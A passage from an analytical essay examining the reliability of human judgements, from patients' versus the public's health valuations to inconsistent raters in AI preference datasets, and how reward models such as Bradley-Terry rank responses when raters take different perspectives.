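| Positive feelings next week | 3.3 too high | Not significant |
| Negative feelings next week | 16.0 too high | 8.1 too high |

Most of these errors are small, and Moeck and colleagues conclude that people forecast reasonably well in everyday life. The last row fits that conclusion less well, since participants overestimated how bad they would feel in the next week by 16 points, a large error by the usual rule of thumb (0.89 standard deviations). Inexperience cannot explain this error, because everyone in the study had already lived through hundreds of weeks.

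Forecasts were closer to what people remembered than to what they had reported at the time. Moeck and colleagues suggest that forecasts and recollections both draw on memory, which is biased. If so, researchers who compare forecasts only with recollections will miss any errors the two share, and people who rate an experience in hindsight may make the same errors as people who forecast it.

In a second study, 69 Stanford students and alumni chose the event they were least looking forward to each day. They rated how they expected to feel about it in the morning and how they had felt in the evening. On a scale from 1 to 5, they overestimated their negative feelings by 0.16 points and underestimated their positive feelings by 0.15. The errors were again small, but these were familiar events only hours away, which are easier to predict than a stranger's next year.

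Moeck and colleagues distinguish absolute accuracy, which means getting the level of a feeling right, from relative accuracy, which means knowing when it will be higher or lower than usual. Their participants had relative accuracy, but they exaggerated the differences. In the first study, a day expected to be 10 points better than usual turned out only 2.6 points better on average. In the second, an event expected to be one point more unpleasant than usual turned out about half a point more unpleasant.

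### Do patients and the public disagree?

Health economists can compare raters who have an illness with raters who do not. In a meta-analysis of 30 studies, Peeters and Stiggelbout found that patients valued health states more highly than the public did. A more recent Dutch study, *Do socio-demographic characteristics and/or health status explain the magnitude of differences...* (van Dongen, van Hooff and colleagues, 2019), had 5,037 people with chronic low back pain rate their own health from 0 to 100 and describe it on the EQ-5D, the adult version of the health questionnaire used for children. The researchers then looked up the values that members of the Dutch public had given to the same descriptions.

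The patients' average was 0.515 and the public's was 0.445, a difference of 0.069 (95% confidence interval 0.063 to 0.076). Patients with back pain in the Netherlands consider a change of 0.03 important.

The interval is narrow because the sample was large, but it does not cover uncertainty about the scale. To convert a rating from 0 to 100 into a QALY value, researchers need to know where each patient would place "dead" and "full health" on the rating scale. Van Dongen's team had not asked, so they used the averages from a survey of the general public, 0.085 and 0.987. A patient who rated her health at 55 therefore received

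(0.55 − 0.085) / (0.987 − 0.085) = 0.516

If the patients would have placed "dead" at 0.20 instead, the same rating would become 0.35/0.787, or 0.445, and the gap would disappear.

People with dementia differed from the public in the opposite direction. In *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values for Dementia Health States*, Rowen, Mulhern and colleagues (2015) had 71 people with mild dementia and 78 members of the public value the same eight descriptions using the time trade-off. The patients gave all eight lower values than the public did, by 0.13 to 0.27. In a parallel comparison, 71 carers of people with dementia also gave lower values than the public, by 0.06 to 0.32.

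Dementia may be worse than the public realises, but the groups also differed in other ways. The interviewers did not tell the public that the descriptions concerned dementia. The patients were 78 years old on average and the public 50, although adjusting for such characteristics made little difference. For 13% of the patients and 1% of the public, the interviewers doubted that the respondent had understood the task. The patients may also have been more willing to give up years in general, since they scored even the description with no problems at 0.82, while the public scored it at 0.96.

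The back-pain patients also rated their own health, while the dementia patients rated descriptions. In a meta-analysis that Rowen and colleagues mention, patients gave higher values than the public when they rated their own health and the public rated a description of it. When both groups rated descriptions, the values were almost identical overall, though patients' values were lower if the researchers used the time trade-off.

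Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, tested the effect of the valuation method. They gave the same 17 health descriptions to 48 people with cancer, 27 people with rheumatoid arthritis and 212 members of the Dutch public. Everyone ranked the descriptions from best to worst, then placed them all on one scale, and finally valued each one separately using the time trade-off. The researchers also added a description of each patient's own health to the set, which the patients judged without knowing it was theirs.

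Patients and the public produced nearly the same rankings and similar ratings on the scale, but in the time trade-off, patients gave clearly higher values to almost every description. Krabbe and colleagues conclude that the method causes much of the usual gap, and that the groups agree when they can compare the descriptions directly. Each person had also placed "dead" and "full health" on the scale, so the researchers did not have to borrow those values from another group.

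This is encouraging for anyone who collects comparisons, but the 17 descriptions ranged from very mild problems to the worst possible health, so raters will agree about most pairs with or without experience. The cancer patients had not lived through most of the health states described either. The researchers interviewed them a few weeks after diagnosis, when 40% reported no problems in any of the five areas.

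Across these studies, patients' values were higher, lower or about the same, depending on the illness, the method and whether patients were rating their own health. If the experience view were right, the values would have differed in a consistent direction.

### Three explanations of the gap

Where patients value their health more highly than the public does, the usual explanation is adaptation. In *Adaptation and illness severity*, Jølstad (2023) describes how people learn new skills, take up different activities and change their goals after becoming ill or disabled. Some also lower their expectations or deny that anything is wrong. He cites research in which people with disabilities report being almost as happy as other people, and argues that healthy people underestimate adaptation. On this explanation, life with the illness improves, and the public fails to predict it.

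A second explanation is that healthy people focus on what the illness takes away. A rater who reads "some problems walking" thinks about walking, while a person with that problem also spends her day eating, working and talking to friends. The public would then overestimate the harm even if patients did not adapt to their illness.

Patients may also use the scale differently. After years of back pain, someone may give 70 points to a day she would once have given 50, because her idea of a good day has changed. The two groups could then give different numbers to the same experience without either misjudging it.

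Researchers can partly separate these explanations. If patients adapt, the gap between their ratings and those of healthy people should grow with time since the illness began. If healthy people focus too narrowly, the gap should shrink when they first describe an ordinary day with the illness. If the groups use the scale differently, the gap should shrink when both place the same set of outcomes on one scale, as Krabbe's participants did.

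The back-pain results are hard to explain by adaptation alone. Jølstad lists chronic pain among the conditions that people find hard to adapt to, yet these patients still valued their health more highly than the public did. The gap did not vary with the severity of pain. It was larger for patients with more limited movement, as one would expect if people adapt to limited movement but not to pain. It was smaller for patients who also had another illness, perhaps because their own ratings reflected effects of that illness that the questionnaire missed.

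Jølstad also lists depression as hard to adapt to and cites a study in which depressed patients valued their health lower than the public did. He mentions Kahneman's explanation that people normally stop paying attention to a situation that stays the same, but pain and depression keep drawing their attention. The public may therefore overestimate the harm of some conditions and underestimate that of others.

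### When an error changes the choice

A rater who chooses between two options does not need to get the level of either one right. Suppose she forecasts that one illness would change a person's happiness by −8 and another by −5, and the true figures are −4 and −2.5. Both forecasts are twice as bad as the experience, but she still chooses the milder illness. If she overestimates only the first illness, she chooses wrongly:

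| | Illness A | Illness B | Better option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast | −8 | −5 | B |
| Experience if she exaggerates both | −4 | −2.5 | B |
| Experience if she exaggerates only A | −4 | −5 | A |

More generally, if V is the true value of an option and e is the error in the forecast,

forecast difference = (V(A) − V(B)) + (e(A) − e(B))

Errors in judging two options reverse their ranking only if they favour the worse option by more than the true difference between the two. An error that affects both options equally therefore doesn't change the ranking.

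Christophe and Hansenne's participants underestimated how good they would feel by 0.8 points after negative events and 0.3 points after positive ones. These errors were too small to mislead someone choosing between a typical event of each kind, because participants predicted averages of 5.7 for negative events and 8.0 for positive ones, and later reported 6.5 and 8.3.

Judgements are more likely to go wrong when the outcomes are close in severity. In Krabbe's study, having some problems with walking lowered the public's ratings by 0.13 and having some pain lowered them by 0.08, so the public considered the walking problems worse. The figures were 0.09 and 0.12 among the cancer patients, and 0.06 and 0.08 among the arthritis patients, so both groups considered the pain worse. A third of the public reported some pain but only 13% had problems with walking, so they may have overestimated how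 bad the less familiar condition was.

However, the differences within the patient groups were small enough to be due to chance. The cancer patients also had only slightly more pain or trouble walking than the public. They were about 20 years older, and their age may explain their answers better than their illness.

Rowen's study contains another possible reversal. One description is of a person who is a little cheerful but very frustrated and quite lonely, and the other is of a person who is not cheerful at all, but not frustrated and only a little lonely. The public preferred the first, by 0.67 to 0.61, and the patients preferred the second, by 0.44 to 0.40. These gaps are small too, and Rowen and colleagues did not test whether the reversal could be chance. If it is real, experience changed how much each part of the description mattered, as well as the overall level of the ratings.

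Raters are most likely to choose wrongly when two options are close and they exaggerate one more than the other. This could happen if people adapt to one faster than the other. The user might soon get used to a new flat but never to driving four hours to see her father, so a rater who imagines only the first month would give the drives too little weight relative to the flat.

People also overestimate some feelings more than others. In Moeck's first study, people overestimated how excited and enthusiastic they would feel the next day, but not how relaxed or peaceful. If raters do the same when they judge someone else's year, they will tend to favour an exciting job over a quiet life near family, even if they have experienced both.

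Raters may also pay more attention to how strong a feeling will be than to how often it will occur. Carlson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Using emotion to guide decisions*, found that people making real choices, such as which medical training programme to rank first, relied most on how intense they expected their feelings to be. They also predicted intensity more accurately than frequency or duration. Medical students who predicted intensity more accurately were more satisfied with their programmes months later. Relying on intensity could still fail when one option involves a single painful farewell and the other a mild irritation every day.

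Exaggerating the emotional effects of both options equally is harmless only if the rater is comparing nothing but feelings. Suppose the move would lower the user's happiness by 4 points, and the higher salary would be worth 6 points to her for other reasons, such as being able to pay for her father's care. Taking the job would leave her 2 points better off than staying. A rater who doubles every emotional effect but judges the value of the salary correctly would see a loss of 8 points and a gain of 6, and advise her to stay.

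## How stable the preference labels used to train AI are

AI developers seldom ask a rater the same question twice, so most preference datasets contain no evidence of whether raters would give the same answers again.

Ghafouri and colleagues analysed ratings of the same or similar items in two datasets. In PRISM, people from many countries chatted with language models and scored the responses on a 100-point scale, and some scored the same short exchange on several occasions. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 (asking about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (asking how to traffic children across a border). Nobody rated a PluriHarms prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of prompts with similar meanings.

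### How often similar prompts got different scores

To find similar prompts, they used a language model that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, they kept pairs that scored at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms. They counted a rater as inconsistent on a pair if her two scores differed by 15 points or more.

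| Dataset | Pairs scored by the same rater | Inconsistent pairs | Median rater's inconsistency rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (19.9%) | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (35.7%) | 36.7% |

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is routine among typical raters. However, their counts include many differences that a careful rater could defend.

In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had the same prompt and the same response. Another 70 had the same prompt but different responses, which a rater may reasonably score differently. When the researchers repeated the analysis on a far larger pool of PRISM pairs, about 55% were inconsistent, and the rate was almost the same for identical prompts (54.8%) as for loosely similar ones (54.0%). If differences between prompts caused the inconsistencies, identical prompts should have produced fewer of them, so differences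 between responses are a more likely cause.

All 673 observations in PluriHarms come from just seven pairs of prompts. The researchers considered the two prompts equivalent in three pairs, and one prompt more harmful than the other in the remaining four. In one of those four, the first prompt asked how a school records and shares grades, and the second asked what personal details the school keeps on its students. Raters agreed with the researchers that the second was more harmful, scoring it 23 points higher on average.

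Across those four pairs, raters scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher in about 106 cases, going by the definitions in the paper's appendix. These correct judgements make up 44% of the 240 inconsistencies. They arise because Li and colleagues built the dataset by having a language model write 11 versions of each original prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful, and keeping up to two. Two similar prompts may therefore differ in harm by design.

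### Forty-four repeated exchanges

A stricter test used 44 cases from PRISM in which the same rater had given the same response to the same prompt, from the same model, scores that differed by at least 15 points, and by 35 on average. Ghafouri and colleagues classified each case by asking, among other things, whether the response was clearly good or bad, whether there were conflicting ways to judge it, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about it.

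| Classification | Cases | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | A response that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a statement about people who lead insurrections scored 63 and 85 |

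The researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. They see this pattern as support for their categories, but deciding that nobody could have a preference about a greeting is almost the same as classifying it as a non-attitude. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

Advice about the job offer is closer to the 14 cases that involved opinions or values. None of these was a non-attitude, and nine were constructed preferences. This is weak evidence that people who rate such advice inconsistently are weighing real considerations differently each time. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers looked only at cases where the scores had changed.

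### Removing the less consistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters from PluriHarms changes the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. For this analysis, they calculated an inconsistency ratio:

inconsistency ratio = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / variance expected in random groups of her scores

A theme is a topic such as privacy or self-harm. The researchers averaged each rater's ratios and split the raters at the median. They then repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote, counting any score above 50 as "harmful".

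Drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters, rather than from all of them, changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%). Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The published figure of 18.7%, or 28 prompts, appears to add up these two separate comparisons, but only the 11.3% measures the effect of removing the less consistent raters. That rate may not apply to other datasets, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose borderline prompts, whose verdicts flip easily. They aimed to take 64% of the prompts from the middle three of their 11 harm levels.

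Another headline figure has a similar problem. Ghafouri and colleagues write in their abstract that filtering out inconsistent raters shifts the average rating by over 13 points. But in the body of the paper, 13.19 points is the gap between the average ratings of the more consistent and less consistent halves. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one raises the overall average by half the gap, or about 6.6 points.

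The ratio is also a doubtful measure of reliability. Suppose a rater scores five privacy prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because she thinks they differ in harm. She could get a high ratio even if she would give the same scores next week. Another rater who scores all five at 90 because they concern privacy would get a low ratio. The ratio therefore partly measures whether people judge by topic or by detail. If people who judge by topic also tend to be stricter, this could help explain why the supposedly consistent raters gave higher harm scores.

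### Inattention and ordinary noise

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the inconsistencies are not simply due to inattention, because they persist among raters who pass attention checks and score clear cases consistently, and because they vary with the wording and the type of content. They also found that raters' age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted inconsistency, so a developer could not easily screen for it.

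This is a good response to the claim that a few bad raters are to blame, but any rater can have ordinary lapses. Someone who passes every attention check may still score a greeting carelessly.

Another objection is that the errors are ordinary noise, which averages out in a large dataset. The researchers answer that some errors are systematic, so averaging may leave them in place. The three equivalent pairs from PluriHarms provide evidence on both objections:

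| Subject of both prompts | Average harm scores | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding security weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

For the app prompts, more than a fifth of raters changed their scores by over 30 points, yet the averages were almost equal, as supporters of averaging would expect. For the reactor prompts, the wording moved the average by 15 points, and adding more raters would not correct that shift. Inattention would not explain it, since careless raters should be equally careless about both kinds of prompt.

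The reactor prompts may not be equivalent, though. One mentions ignoring alarms, while the other mentions maximising power output, which sounds less like sabotage. Some raters may have noticed this and scored the prompts differently on purpose.

### Choosing between kidney patients

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem of equivalent wording by repeating the same questions. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They saw eight facts about each patient, including the patient's number of dependent children, years of life gained from a transplant, time on the waiting list and past violent crimes.

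Of the 1,410 people who took part, the researchers analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions. The sessions were about two days apart. Each contained 60 comparisons, and six of these appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the facts and the patients to make the repeated comparisons hard to recognise.

In the easiest comparisons, seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the hardest, four favoured each. Depending on the comparison, participants departed from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was harder. Someone tossing a coin would do so about 34% to 38% of the time over six to ten repetitions.

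Keswani and colleagues argue that this instability is not just random noise, because it is related to how difficult people found the comparison and how many facts they used. But the averaging view also predicts more reversals in hard cases, so the link with difficulty does not distinguish a change of mind from noise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, for example, a person whose scores for two patients differ by about 2.75 will choose the one she values less 6% of the time, rising to 20% if the scores differ by about 1.4.

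### Separating a change of mind from noise

To separate noise from changes of mind, Keswani and colleagues estimated the rule each participant seemed to follow in each session. They fitted a simple statistical model to the participant's 60 choices, which gave a weight to each fact about the patients. They then used the models from different sessions to predict choices for 10,000 random pairs of patients, and measured how often the predictions agreed, after allowing for chance agreement. Varying answers look like noise if the participant's rule stays the same, but she may have changed her mind if the rule itself changes.

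They split participants at the median on both measures:

| | Stable rule | Unstable rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stable answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Unstable answers | 55 people | 153 people |

Participants with stable answers relied increasingly on the fact they considered most important. Those with unstable answers but a stable rule used many facts throughout. Those whose answers and rule were both unstable also used many facts, but the weight they gave each fact changed a lot from one session to the next. They answered faster than the second group, which suggests they deliberated less.

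This method does not fully separate participants whose answers are noisy from those whose rule keeps changing. Because it estimates eight weights from only 60 choices, random answers also make the weights unstable. This could produce the strong correlation (0.65) between the two kinds of stability.

A better test of whether the instability is only noise is to compare different time gaps. If it were only noise, models fitted two days apart should disagree as much as models fitted a week apart. Converse used the same reasoning when he compared survey answers over two and four years. Keswani and colleagues found that agreement fell as the gap grew, but the correlation was only −0.12. Some participants' rules probably changed, though most of the variation has other causes.

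Instability also made choices harder to predict. The researchers trained a separate neural network for each participant on 80% of that person's choices and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. When they instead trained one language model on everyone's choices, the gap was 5 points, but the model predicted every group worse than the individual networks did.

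Noise alone would produce gaps like these, because nobody can predict a random answer, but it would not make a model less accurate over time. For people who were unstable on both measures, models trained on one session became less accurate on later ones, and the trend was significant for three of the four sessions used for training. The decline was only a few percentage points, which again suggests a little real change and a lot of noise.

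People who really did change their decision rule and came to rely on fewer facts may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired. A developer should probably follow their later choices if they had worked out what mattered, and their earlier ones if they were tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right, and recommend also asking people for their reasons. Those reasons may not be reliable either, since people sometimes defend a choice they never made, which psychologists call choice blindness.

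### Telling raters how to judge

Developers could try to make preference labels more stable by giving raters a clearer standard, but some have left much of the decision to the raters. Anthropic, for example, wrote that for one of its datasets it largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful.

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o compare pairs of responses on 21 principles, then looked at the pairs where at least one principle favoured a response and none opposed it. Human raters had still chosen the other response in 28.9% of these pairs in Anthropic's dataset and 14.4% in another safety dataset. The raters may have been consistently following other standards, since nobody had given them this list of principles, and GPT-4o may have misapplied some of the principles. The results therefore do not show that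 the raters would have changed their answers if asked again.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether researchers can get raters to judge by a chosen rule. Raters compared short paths taken by a vehicle in a simple computer game. Each move subtracted 1 point, each coin added 1 and reaching the goal added 50. The raters learned these values beforehand, but they could still judge a path either by the points it had already earned (its partial return) or by how far it fell short of the best possible play (its regret).

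The two rules can disagree. Suppose two paths start seven moves from the goal, and the only coins are the two on path A:

| | Path A | Path B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Points from three moves and any coins | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
| Moves still needed to reach the goal | 10 | 4 |
| Best score still available | 50 − 10 = 40 | 50 − 4 = 46 |
| Total with the best play from there | 39 | 43 |

Path A has the higher partial return, but path B leads to a higher total. Choosing which measure to use is like choosing whether to judge the user's job as of Friday or by where it leaves her a year later, so these experiments come closest of the studies to testing perspective.

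The researchers tried showing raters the relevant score, training them to calculate it, and changing the question:

| Method | Raters per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Show the score for each path | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Train raters, then test them on the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train raters, then test them on a new game | 10 | Yes | No |
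| Change the question | 9 | Yes, but small | Not significant |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used "Which path do you prefer?" as their control question. Asking instead which path had better immediate outcomes moved answers towards partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect, perhaps because people's untrained choices already fitted the regret rule fairly well. Raters who had to learn the regret rule and then a new game reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect that fatigue prevented them from applying the rule.

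These groups were small. The statistical tests also treated each label as independent, although every rater supplied dozens, so the results are less certain than the significance levels imply.

Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random teleportation, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make raters consider both the points earned and the vehicle's final position. The question produced a significant shift towards the regret rule but not towards the intended rule. A developer who rewrites an instruction would therefore need to check which rule raters adopt.

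When raters followed a rule more closely, the resulting AI system did not always improve. Raters trained to judge by partial return did so well, but reward models fitted to their answers produced near-optimal play less often than those fitted to the untrained group's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of inferring the game's point values from partial-return judgements.

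### Whose life and which century

None of these studies tests whether labels change with the person whose life is at stake. The kidney participants always judged two strangers from outside. Someone who gives the same answer ten times might still reverse it if one of the patients were her father, or if she imagined being a patient herself. The PRISM and PluriHarms analyses compare repeated or similar items, but not judgements made from different perspectives. The vehicle game varies how far ahead raters look, but only by a few moves, and nobody's life is involved. Raters in these studies never judged an outcome a century away.

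The kidney results help interpret the health studies, which had no repeated questions of this kind. If someone gives their less common answer 6% of the time, two of their answers to the same question will differ about 11% of the time (2 × 0.06 × 0.94). At 20%, they will differ 32% of the time. In the Hungarian study, 11% of pairs switched between better and worse than death when the perspective changed. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but that many pairs could switch even if the perspective stayed the same.

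A developer could measure the effect of perspective by having the same raters compare the two pieces of job advice on four different days, twice as if choosing for themselves and twice for the user. If 20% of raters changed their answer when the perspective stayed the same and 35% changed it when the perspective switched, the 15-point difference would be the effect of perspective. With 500 raters, that difference would have a margin of error of about 5 or 6 points. At Lambert's estimated price per label, the 2,000 labels would cost roughly $2,000 to $20,000 or more.

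## What a reward model learns from judgements that shift

A reward model gives each response a single score, even when raters judged that response from different perspectives. In the job example, suppose raters who imagine being the user choose the advice to take the job 90% of the time, while raters who think about the father choose it 30%. The developer usually doesn't know which perspective each rater took, so the training data mix both groups' choices.

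### One score for two perspectives

Let q be the share of all labels that favour the job, and d the job's score minus the remote trial's score. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the predicted probability of choosing the job is s(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). The average misfit is

misfit = −q × ln(s(d)) − (1 − q) × ln(1 − s(d))

The slope of this curve is s(d) − q, so the misfit is smallest when s(d) = q. Solving for d gives

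d = ln(q/(1 − q))

If half the raters take each perspective, q is 60% and the gap is +0.41, so the reward model ranks the job first. If only 20% imagine being the user, q falls to 42% and the gap to −0.32, so the model ranks the remote trial first.

| Raters who imagine being the user | Labels favouring the job | Fitted gap | Average of the two perspectives' gaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 90% | +2.20 | +2.20 |
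| 50% | 60% | +0.41 | +0.67 |
| 30% | 48% | −0.08 | +0.07 |
| 20% | 42% | −0.32 | −0.24 |
| 0% | 30% | −0.85 | −0.85 |

The ranking reverses when fewer than a third of the raters imagine being the user. This can happen without anyone making an error or changing their mind, for example, if the developer recruits different people or words the instructions so that more of them think about the father. Collecting more labels from the same mix of raters would give a more precise estimate of the 42% but wouldn't show where it came from.

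The last column averages the gaps that each perspective would produce alone, weighted by how many raters take it. With 30% of raters imagining being the user, this average favours the job, but the fitted gap favours the remote trial. The two can differ because a group's share of choices can't exceed 100%, so a very strong preference adds little more to q than a fairly strong one.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that no number of anonymous labels is enough to determine the ranking by average score. In the 30% row, raters choose the job 48% of the time and the average gap is +0.07. They would also choose it 48% of the time if they all took one perspective and were almost indifferent, but the average gap would then be −0.08. The developer would see the same labels in both cases, even though the average scores rank the advice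 in opposite orders.

Shirali and colleagues consider the average of the perspectives' scores the natural target. The data depend only on differences between scores within a perspective, so adding 10 to every score from one perspective would leave them unchanged. They show that only a weighted sum of the perspectives' scores gives a ranking that is unaffected by such changes, and they see little reason to weight people unequally. This argument rules out many other formulas, but it does not put the perspectives on a common scale. A gap of 2.20 means that raters who imagine being the user choose the job very consistently, not that the job would do her more good than the remote trial would do her father.

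A developer could sometimes detect a mix of perspectives by comparing three responses. Suppose raters with one perspective prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, while for raters with the other perspective both figures are 30%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the two groups would then prefer A to C 99% and 16% of the time, respectively. In an even mix of the two groups, 60% of labels would favor A over B, 60% B over C, and 57% A over C. But a single Bradley-Terry model that fits the first two figures would predict 69% for the third. The developer would need many labels for each pair to detect this mismatch, and many preference datasets have only one.

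### Ranking by Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's answer but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's perspective or income. They proved that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to such labels ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure borrowed from a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to the alternatives, so when there are more than two responses, the ranking also depends on which other responses raters saw.

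The proof assumes unlimited labels, with every pair of responses equally likely to be compared. At the best fit, each response's predicted win rate equals its observed win rate. Raising a response's score raises its predicted win rate against every other response, so responses that win more often must have higher scores.

A count of wins doesn't measure how much each comparison matters to the people making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college and learns from its users' feedback. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. The reward model therefore gives information about the grant a low score. This saves most users a little reading time, but the students who need the grant may never hear of it.

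Shirali and colleagues give an example in which a third response reverses the ranking of the other two. Here are their numbers applied to the job, with half the raters taking each perspective:

| Advice | Score when imagining being the user | Score when thinking of the father | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take the job | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Ask for a remote trial | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Turn the job down | 4 | 4 | 4 |

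The remote trial has a higher Borda count than the job if advice to turn the job down makes up 2% of the alternatives, but a lower count if it makes up 4%. Even unlimited labels would not prevent this reversal, but it would have little effect on training because the two counts are almost equal in both cases.

Once raters mix perspectives, more random error in their choices can also change which response ranks first. If all three responses are equally common, and a response's comparisons with itself count as half a win, the job wins 52.4% of its comparisons and the remote trial wins 50.7%. If the raters' choices become noisier, so that each score difference has half its usual effect, the job wins 51.3% and the remote trial wins 52.3%.

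A response that nobody likes much can also win. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries narrowly have the highest Borda count, but they have the lowest average score.

Shirali and colleagues found a similar result in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. The Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, although it was each political group's second or third preference. The average score ranked "not at all likely" first. They had to estimate each group's scores from a statistical model, so the example is only tentative evidence about real preferences.

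### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which trains the reward model to predict a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. In the job example, scores for the remote trial would spread widely around 5, while those for turning the job down would cluster around 4. A wide spread is a sign to the developer that something unrecorded may be affecting the labels.

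The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's preference data. Raters had chosen the more helpful and honest response in one part of the data, and had preferred responses that did not go along with harmful requests in the other. The researchers trained a single model on both parts without telling it which criterion applied. The hidden criterion was detectable in the model's predicted distributions, which showed greater uncertainty where helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted.

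This uncertainty helped against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. Many make a harmful answer look like the helpful one. When the researchers penalised responses with uncertain scores, the model favoured jailbroken answers much less often.

Caution is less obviously right for the job advice. A developer who judged each response by its lower score would compare 3, 1 and 4 and favour turning the job down, even though that response has the lowest average. Like Rawls's rule, this protects whoever would do worst, and adopting it means taking a moral position. A wide spread also doesn't show whether raters had different perspectives or were careless, because Siththaranjan and colleagues count random error as hidden context too.

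Later methods try to identify whose preferences a label expresses. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* describes a method that infers a hidden variable for each rater and adjusts the scores to it. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats conflicting group preferences as separate goals and looks for a system that cannot serve one group better without serving another worse. Both methods suit lasting differences between people, but a single variable for each rater could miss the change when a rater thinks of the user in one comparison and the father in the next.

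A simpler solution is to collect more information with the labels. Shirali and colleagues show that pairing each label with another from the same person allows a partial correction. If every type of user labels every comparison, a developer can learn the right ranking by training the chatbot directly on the choices, without a reward model. But their method uses only the comparisons on which all the types agree, and they prove that no method of this kind can use the rest and still guarantee the right ranking. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type, which costs more. Perspectives are easier to record than types of user, because a developer can assign them and ask the same rater to judge from each.

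### Choices that raters did not notice changing

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters know which response they chose. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and explained half of their choices on a page that showed only one response. In four cases, this page showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it.

The workers noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 workers missed all four of their swaps. One worker had chosen an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. When the page instead showed the rejected response, which called Lucifer a planet, the worker praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

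Wu concludes that the way developers collect preferences shapes the preferences themselves. But the workers' failure to notice a swap does not show that their original labels were wrong. They had already chosen, and in ordinary labelling nobody reverses a label afterwards. To notice the swap, they had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked, without seeing both, so even a worker who had chosen carefully could have forgotten and missed it.

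The workers' explanations point the same way:

| Explanation given after a swap | Share of swaps |
| --- | --- |
| Noticed that the response was the wrong one | 9.0% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the response originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the swapped response | 21.0% |
| Too vague to fit either response | 35.5% |

Only the third group clearly defended a choice they had not made. Even they may have chosen sensibly between two close responses and then found something good to say about the other. Measuring reliability would require showing the same pairs again and asking for a new choice, which Wu leaves for future work.

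More worryingly, the workers in Wu's study agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs. If each pair had one right answer and both sets of raters made independent errors at the same rate, about a third of each set's labels would be wrong. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the original raters 63% of the time, which by the same calculation implies that about 24% of labels are wrong, compared with Wu's estimate of 10% to 15%. Differences in taste could also explain some of the disagreement.

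The swaps are better evidence that raters' stated reasons, which Keswani and colleagues recommended collecting, can be unreliable. Swaps may also change what people want. In earlier experiments with photographs of faces, people who believed they had chosen a face they had rejected tended to favour it later. This supports the construction view, since a false belief about one choice influenced later choices.

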